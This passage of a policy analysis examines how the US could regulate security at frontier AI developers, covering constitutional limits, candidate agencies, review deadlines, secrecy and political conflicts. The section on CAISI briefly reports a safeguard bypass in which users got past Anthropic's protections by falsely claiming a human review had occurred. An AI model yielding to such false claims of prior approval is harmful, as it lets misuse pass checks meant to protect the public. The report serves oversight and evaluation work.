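The US Constitution limits how the government can collect evidence and impose these sanctions. The Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in.

The Court has made an exception for a few closely regulated businesses, such as liquor and gun dealers, mines and junkyards. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it declined to add hotels. Frontier AI has been almost unregulated until now, so relying on this exception would be risky. Using private auditors might not avoid the problem. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal rules.

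Congress could meet this limit by letting inspectors apply for an administrative warrant. They would need only a reasonable inspection plan that applied to every covered developer, not evidence of a crime. A judge could issue the warrant without telling the developer, which would keep the visit a surprise. For document requests, the law could let the developer object to a neutral decision-maker before facing any penalty for refusing. Congress could also make consent to inspections a condition of federal contracts.

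### Jury trials for civil fines

The Securities and Exchange Commission fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 after a hearing before one of its own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury trial because the fine was meant to punish him and the charge, securities fraud, closely resembled the fraud claims that courts have long tried before juries.

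The fines in Mitch and colleagues' model would be open to the same challenge, because the regulator would impose them itself. The government could cite *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which allowed an agency to fine employers without a jury for breaking new safety rules, and which *Jarkesy* did not overrule. It would argue that a duty to protect model weights is also new. The developer would answer that carelessness with dangerous property is ordinary negligence.

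The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this argument by requiring the attorney general to sue for the penalty in court, where the developer can ask for a jury. A judge may still decide the amount, as the Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987). But a trial could take years while the backup stays exposed. The government should therefore ask for a repair order at the same time, because a judge can generally grant one without a jury. The court would also need to keep details of the developer's security out of the public record.

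### Public power in private hands

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. A law that automatically shut down any developer that failed a private audit could face a similar objection, particularly if the auditor also worked for a competitor.

Private bodies can do much of the work if a public authority keeps the final decision. The Supreme Court upheld a revised coal law in 1940 because private boards only proposed prices and a government commission could reject them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed an agency to rely on a private company's financial projections for similar reasons. Grid regulation works similarly. NERC writes standards and proposes fines, but FERC approves the standards and can review the fines.

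AI auditors should report facts and recommend repairs, while officials decide whether the developer broke the law. Officials must have enough staff to examine each report and be able to disagree with it. If they approved every report without examining it, a developer could argue that the auditor was the real regulator.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has more freedom to make companies disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services. That case was about advertising, and courts disagree about how far it applies beyond that. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such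 as hate speech.

A public report that the developer completed its audit in June and repaired two critical failings is factual. Requiring the developer to state that its model threatens humanity would be much harder to defend, because the developer may sincerely disagree. Safety frameworks fall in between, since they include both facts about security and opinions about which risks matter.

The public report should therefore cover only the audit's scope, the standard used, the number of serious failings and the dates they were fixed. The developer could send its more debatable risk assessments to the regulator in confidence, which is easier to justify than making it publish them. The regulator could also write the public notice itself, so the developer would not have to endorse a conclusion it rejects.

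## Which public body would run the system

No American agency now has the skills, legal power and money for all six tasks that a single audit finding can involve. For example, an auditor might report that a forgotten backup of a developer's best model sits on a server open to 300 employees. The government must already have written a standard that forbids such a backup and decided that the standard applies to this developer. An official then has to receive the report and keep it secret. Afterwards, the government may have to check whether the auditor missed anything else, warn the developer if foreign spies are looking for such servers, and order a penalty if the backup is still there in 90 days.

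As of December 1, 2026, the main candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Power over developers | Expertise | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None; tests models by agreement | Testing AI models | $10 million a year, no permanent director |
| NSA | Decides which models count as "covered" but can't make developers take part | Foreign spies and breaking into networks | Classified |
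| CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | None specific to AI developers | Defending networks | About $2.6 billion a year for all its work |
| New under secretary of commerce | Would set minimum requirements under the FRONTIER Act | Would have to hire it | Does not exist yet |
| Five-member board | Would decide major cases in the strictest RAND model | Depends on the appointees | Does not exist yet |

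### CAISI

CAISI has the most experience with the models themselves. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that it could look for national security risks. Its work with Anthropic showed that users could get past the company's safeguards by, for example, claiming that a human had already carried out a review, and Anthropic fixed the problem. All of this work was model evaluation, so CAISI would have to learn how to supervise security audits.

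CAISI would also need legal power. Congress has never formally authorized the center. The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would do so and allow it $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. On June 25, the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put the center into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Under the Obernolte-Trahan draft, however, CAISI would evaluate models and write voluntary guidelines, so even with ten times its present budget it could not order a developer to delete a backup, for example.

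The center currently has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, the administration pushed out Collin Burns four days into the job, after White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post, according to SecureWorld. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, has been acting director since.

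By October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

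### The NSA and CISA

The NSA knows how foreign intelligence services break into networks, because it does the same work abroad. It would be the best agency to warn developers and to supply testers who can imitate a state attacker. Mitch and colleagues point out that testers from the NSA and CISA already work for defense contractors free of charge. Executive Order 14409 put the NSA in charge of classifying the most capable models, but the agency has no legal power to fine developers or inspect their servers.

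CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and public bodies defend their networks. On November 12, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for it in fiscal 2027, including at least $5 million for automated security testing and similar work for civilian agencies. MeriTalk puts the total at roughly $77 million above the year before, an increase more than seven times CAISI's whole budget. But CISA also has to help protect water systems, hospitals and local governments, and the proposal includes more than $60 million to fill critical positions, which suggests the agency is short of staff.

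CISA has experience reviewing security plans and inspecting sites because it enforced the chemical plant standards until that program's legal authority expired in 2023. The AI Kill Switch Act would give CISA's parent department the power to order shutdowns. That power would suit an emergency better than a dispute over how many administrators can approve a transfer.

### A new Commerce office or a board

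The FRONTIER Act would give most of the work to the Commerce Department, from setting minimum requirements to issuing emergency orders. Making one department responsible would help Congress know whom to question if a known weakness went unrepaired. But the under secretary would start with no staff and have 180 days to write the first rules.

The department also promotes American technology exports, which can conflict with supervising the companies that make the technology. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a data center company that Commerce agents had investigated for months on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The report does not show that Nvidia's lawyers affected the case, but an AI regulator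 in the same department would face suspicions of company influence whenever it dropped a case.

Mitch and colleagues would add a five-member board to a rebuilt CAISI inside the Commerce Department. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. The board would set the computing thresholds and oversee major decisions on policy and enforcement. A director with a staff of security and regulatory experts would review plans and inspect sites. A five-member board is harder to pressure than one person, and disagreements among its members would leave a record.

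But Senate confirmation does not determine who can remove board members. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two federal labor boards while they challenged their dismissals in court, even though the law allowed their removal only for cause. If Congress gave AI board members fixed terms, the president might still be able to remove them early.

Bloomberg reported in July that administration officials were considering an independent regulator modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that supervises American stockbrokers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Such a body could pay market salaries. A public authority above it would need the final say over sanctions, for the same constitutional reasons that apply to private auditors.

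### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, its recommendations are due around February 1, 2027.

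The Force's stated job is to coordinate federal agencies. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, in The News, noted at the time that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have. The Force will study how companies now report AI breaches, how the government could respond better under existing law, and what Congress might do. Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion and compares it to the risk models that banks built with their regulators.

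A president cannot give a task force the power to inspect or fine companies unless a statute already grants that power to the government. The task force's members keep the powers of their own agencies. For example, if a developer falsely advertised that only 40 people could access its model weights, the FTC might be able to sue it for deceiving customers, as it could have before the task force existed.

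### What understaffing has done elsewhere

The US health department enforces the security rules for medical records under a law called HIPAA. According to Mitch and colleagues, its investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 people at one point, while breaches and complaints rose substantially. Even if the number of cases had stayed the same, each remaining investigator would have had 43% more work.

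The department relied mainly on self-assessments in the early years. When it began to audit a sample of organizations, it found widespread violations, and many of the organizations lacked basic protection for electronic records. In 2024 its inspector general concluded that the audits were still too narrow to show whether those records were safe. An understaffed regulator can keep up the number of audits by making each one shallower, and outsiders may not notice.

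Delay can also make a rule harder to comply with. FedRAMP's backlog, for example, led some agencies to use uncertified cloud services. The chemical program failed more slowly, as its guidance went out of date. When its authority lapsed, officials who knew the plants could no longer enforce anything.

Mitch and colleagues drew these examples largely from government watchdogs, which look for failures, so the examples do not show how often understaffed regulators fail. More investigators might also have prevented only a few of the health breaches. But the examples do show that a law needs a budget that grows with the regulator's workload and no expiry date that Congress might forget.

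An AI regulator would have far fewer organizations to oversee than HIPAA's enforcers. HIPAA covers more than a million organizations, so 60 investigators had over 16,000 each. With ten frontier developers, 60 officials would mean six per company. Khan argues that with about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves without first building a private assessment industry. Her main concern is hiring. Running tests on a finished model is fairly cheap, but experts who can interpret the results also get offers from the developers. Rules that sped up hiring would not close the pay gap between government and the developers. A regulator that hired from the developers would also need rules on recusal.

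### Reviews with a deadline

Under OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework, CAISI would review the most capable models before release. If CAISI ran out of time, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan concludes that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity, and that it would bind developers least when the agency had the most work.

The American AI Security Act would also let a developer release its model if the NSA missed its 30-day deadline, which could be extended by another 30 days. A missed deadline would matter more under the bill than under OpenAI's plan, because the NSA's recommendations would generally be binding, while CAISI's would not.

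Suppose a review takes a team of 20 people 40 days, roughly the same labor as Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI. Every review would run past the first 30 days, so the agency would always need the extension. One team could complete about nine reviews a year. Five developers that each released a new model every two months would submit 30 models a year, which would take four teams to review. At $500,000 per person per year (an invented figure that includes secure offices and computing), each team would cost $10 million a year, as much as CAISI's budget. An agency with two teams could complete 18 reviews a year, so at least 12 of the 30 models would be released without one.

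Four teams would still fall behind when developers released models at the same time, as competitors often do. If all five developers submitted a model in the same week, the first four reviews would finish on day 40. The fifth would then run until day 80, but the developer could release the model on day 60, when the review was half done.

Khan suggests replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension. Twenty more days would be enough in this example. But waiting costs the developer money, and an agency that can always extend a deadline has little reason to meet it. De Mooy therefore wants the developer to be free to release the model when the period ends, unless the government names a specific legal power to restrict it and explains why.

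A law could combine the two proposals by allowing one further extension of fixed length if the agency explained the delay in writing, and applying De Mooy's rule after that. Avoiding the delay would be cheaper. Suppose the new model would add 10% to the sales of a developer that earns $55 million a day. A 20-day delay would cost the developer $110 million, while a fifth team would cost $10 million a year. A fee on developers could pay for the team and leave them better off.

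Deadlines matter less for a continuing security duty. A developer must still protect its weights even if nobody reads its audit report for six months, although a forgotten backup would stay exposed in the meantime. Delay is a bigger problem for sanctions such as the FRONTIER Act's provisional suspension orders, which would last at most 45 days. If the Commerce Department lacked the staff to hold the hearing and write the findings in that time, an order could lapse while the danger remained.

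### Secrecy and public accountability

Secrecy keeps thieves from learning each developer's weaknesses, and classification lets the NSA explain how it learned of a threat without exposing its sources. Commerce would have difficulty using classified material today. Khan notes that there are not yet usable security clearances and channels for other agencies to feed classified information into a Commerce review.

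But secrecy also hides a regulator's mistakes. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy. La Nación reports that in August members of Congress began asking why. In July the White House reportedly showed a draft of its testing standards to the leading developers, who have an interest in weaker requirements, and asked for their comments. The draft was not public, so independent experts who might have found a weak requirement could not review it.

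De Mooy proposes classifying technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. Each year the government would publish how many models it had reviewed and what it decided, and it would promptly announce any restriction on a model. A security regulator could similarly publish how many critical weaknesses auditors found and how long repairs took. With only five developers, readers might guess which company a figure referred to, so the regulator could wait to publish the figures until every repair had passed its re-test.

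Congress can receive information that can't be made public. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror, and the bill includes protections for classified information. The law should name the committees. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

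### An agency that keeps software flaws

Suppose NSA testers break into a developer's network through a previously unknown flaw in a widely used storage program. If they report it, the developer and everyone else can install a fix. If they keep it secret, the NSA can use the same flaw to spy on a foreign government, but the developer's weights remain exposed to anyone else who discovers it.

The conflict between disclosing software flaws so they can be fixed and keeping them secret for offensive use predates frontier AI. In April 2017, hackers published a tool called EternalBlue, widely attributed to the NSA, that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. In May, attackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Several US agencies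 now decide together whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw, and those representing defense take part but cannot block a decision to keep it secret.

Supporters of a role for the NSA can reply that people who break into networks for a living are better at finding weaknesses than anyone else. Britain combines cyber defence with signals intelligence, since its National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. Keeping the NSA out of the system altogether would leave developers with less help against foreign intelligence services.

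The law could let a civilian regulator use the NSA's skills without letting the NSA grade developers. NSA testers would work at the regulator's request, and the regulator would own the results. The testers would have, say, ten days to tell the developer about every flaw they used. The law should also limit what the NSA may do with a model it receives for review. A developer that suspected the agency of using its unreleased model to search for new flaws would have good reason to hand over as little as possible.

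### Customer, regulator and adversary

In 2026, the federal government was Anthropic's customer, its regulator and its political opponent at the same time.

The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to SecureWorld. A federal judge later called the label "Orwellian". In April, Burns lost his job at CAISI over his connection to Anthropic. In June, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that took two of the company's models offline for nineteen days. There is no public proof that the Pentagon dispute led to the June order, but officials disclosed neither their security concern nor a standard at the time, so outsiders could not rule out retaliation.

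The Pentagon had a reasonable interest of its own. A military has to know that a system will work when needed, and it may not want a supplier to decide which lawful missions the system can support. The Pentagon could have protected that interest by buying from another supplier. The supply-chain label went further by presenting a disagreement over terms of use as a danger to national security.

A security regulator would give officials more power to misuse. They would hold a list of each developer's weaknesses, and could cite a minor one to suspend a company that had angered the president or ignore a serious one at a company whose models the military needed. Officials can also grant early access to new models as a favor. De Mooy writes that the government has approved about 100 organizations to use new models before the public and has not published how it chooses them.

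Moving CAISI's staff closer to the White House increases this risk. Critics quoted in the Associated Press story worry that officials could alter or suppress the center's findings, while others think the move could bring it more influence and money. The argument for the move is reasonable, since CAISI has had little of either at the Commerce Department. But Congress could provide the money without giving the president's advisers control over individual findings.

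### Dividing the work

These conflicts are a reason to split the six tasks. Senator Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have NIST write the standards. CAISI could supply knowledge of how models behave. Khan warns that standards written with the companies can become industry rules under a government name. She would let companies contribute expertise but leave the final text to the public body, which would publish its methods and have outsiders validate them.

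A Commerce Department office under a board could decide which developers are covered, receive the confidential reports and recheck a sample of each auditor's work. The NSA and CISA would share intelligence and lend testers, but would have no vote on penalties. The Pentagon and other agencies that buy models could report concerns to the regulator like anyone else. Except in an emergency, the board could impose heavy sanctions only if there were a published standard, an auditor's finding and a missed repair deadline. An official with a grudge would then have to persuade several people outside their own agency.

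The developer would also need a way to challenge the government's decisions. De Mooy wants the government to explain each decision in writing, state what the company must do to lift a restriction, and allow an appeal to a different authority. A court should be able to review the decision quickly, with a judge reading classified evidence in private if necessary. Courts alone are an uncertain protection, since two courts reached different results within weeks of each other in Anthropic's dispute with the government.

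Some failures hurt the public but give no company a reason to appeal. For example, a favored developer would be unlikely to complain if the regulator overlooked its forgotten backup. An inspector general with access to the unredacted audits could find the omission and report it to Congress. De Mooy would require the reviewing body to notify an inspector general or Congress when it missed a required report, and would have its authority expire if it kept missing them. Expiry would be a mistake for security duties because, as the chemical program shows, it would release developers from their obligations when the regulator failed. Congress could instead limit the leadership's discretion or replace the officials while keeping the duty to protect the weights in force.
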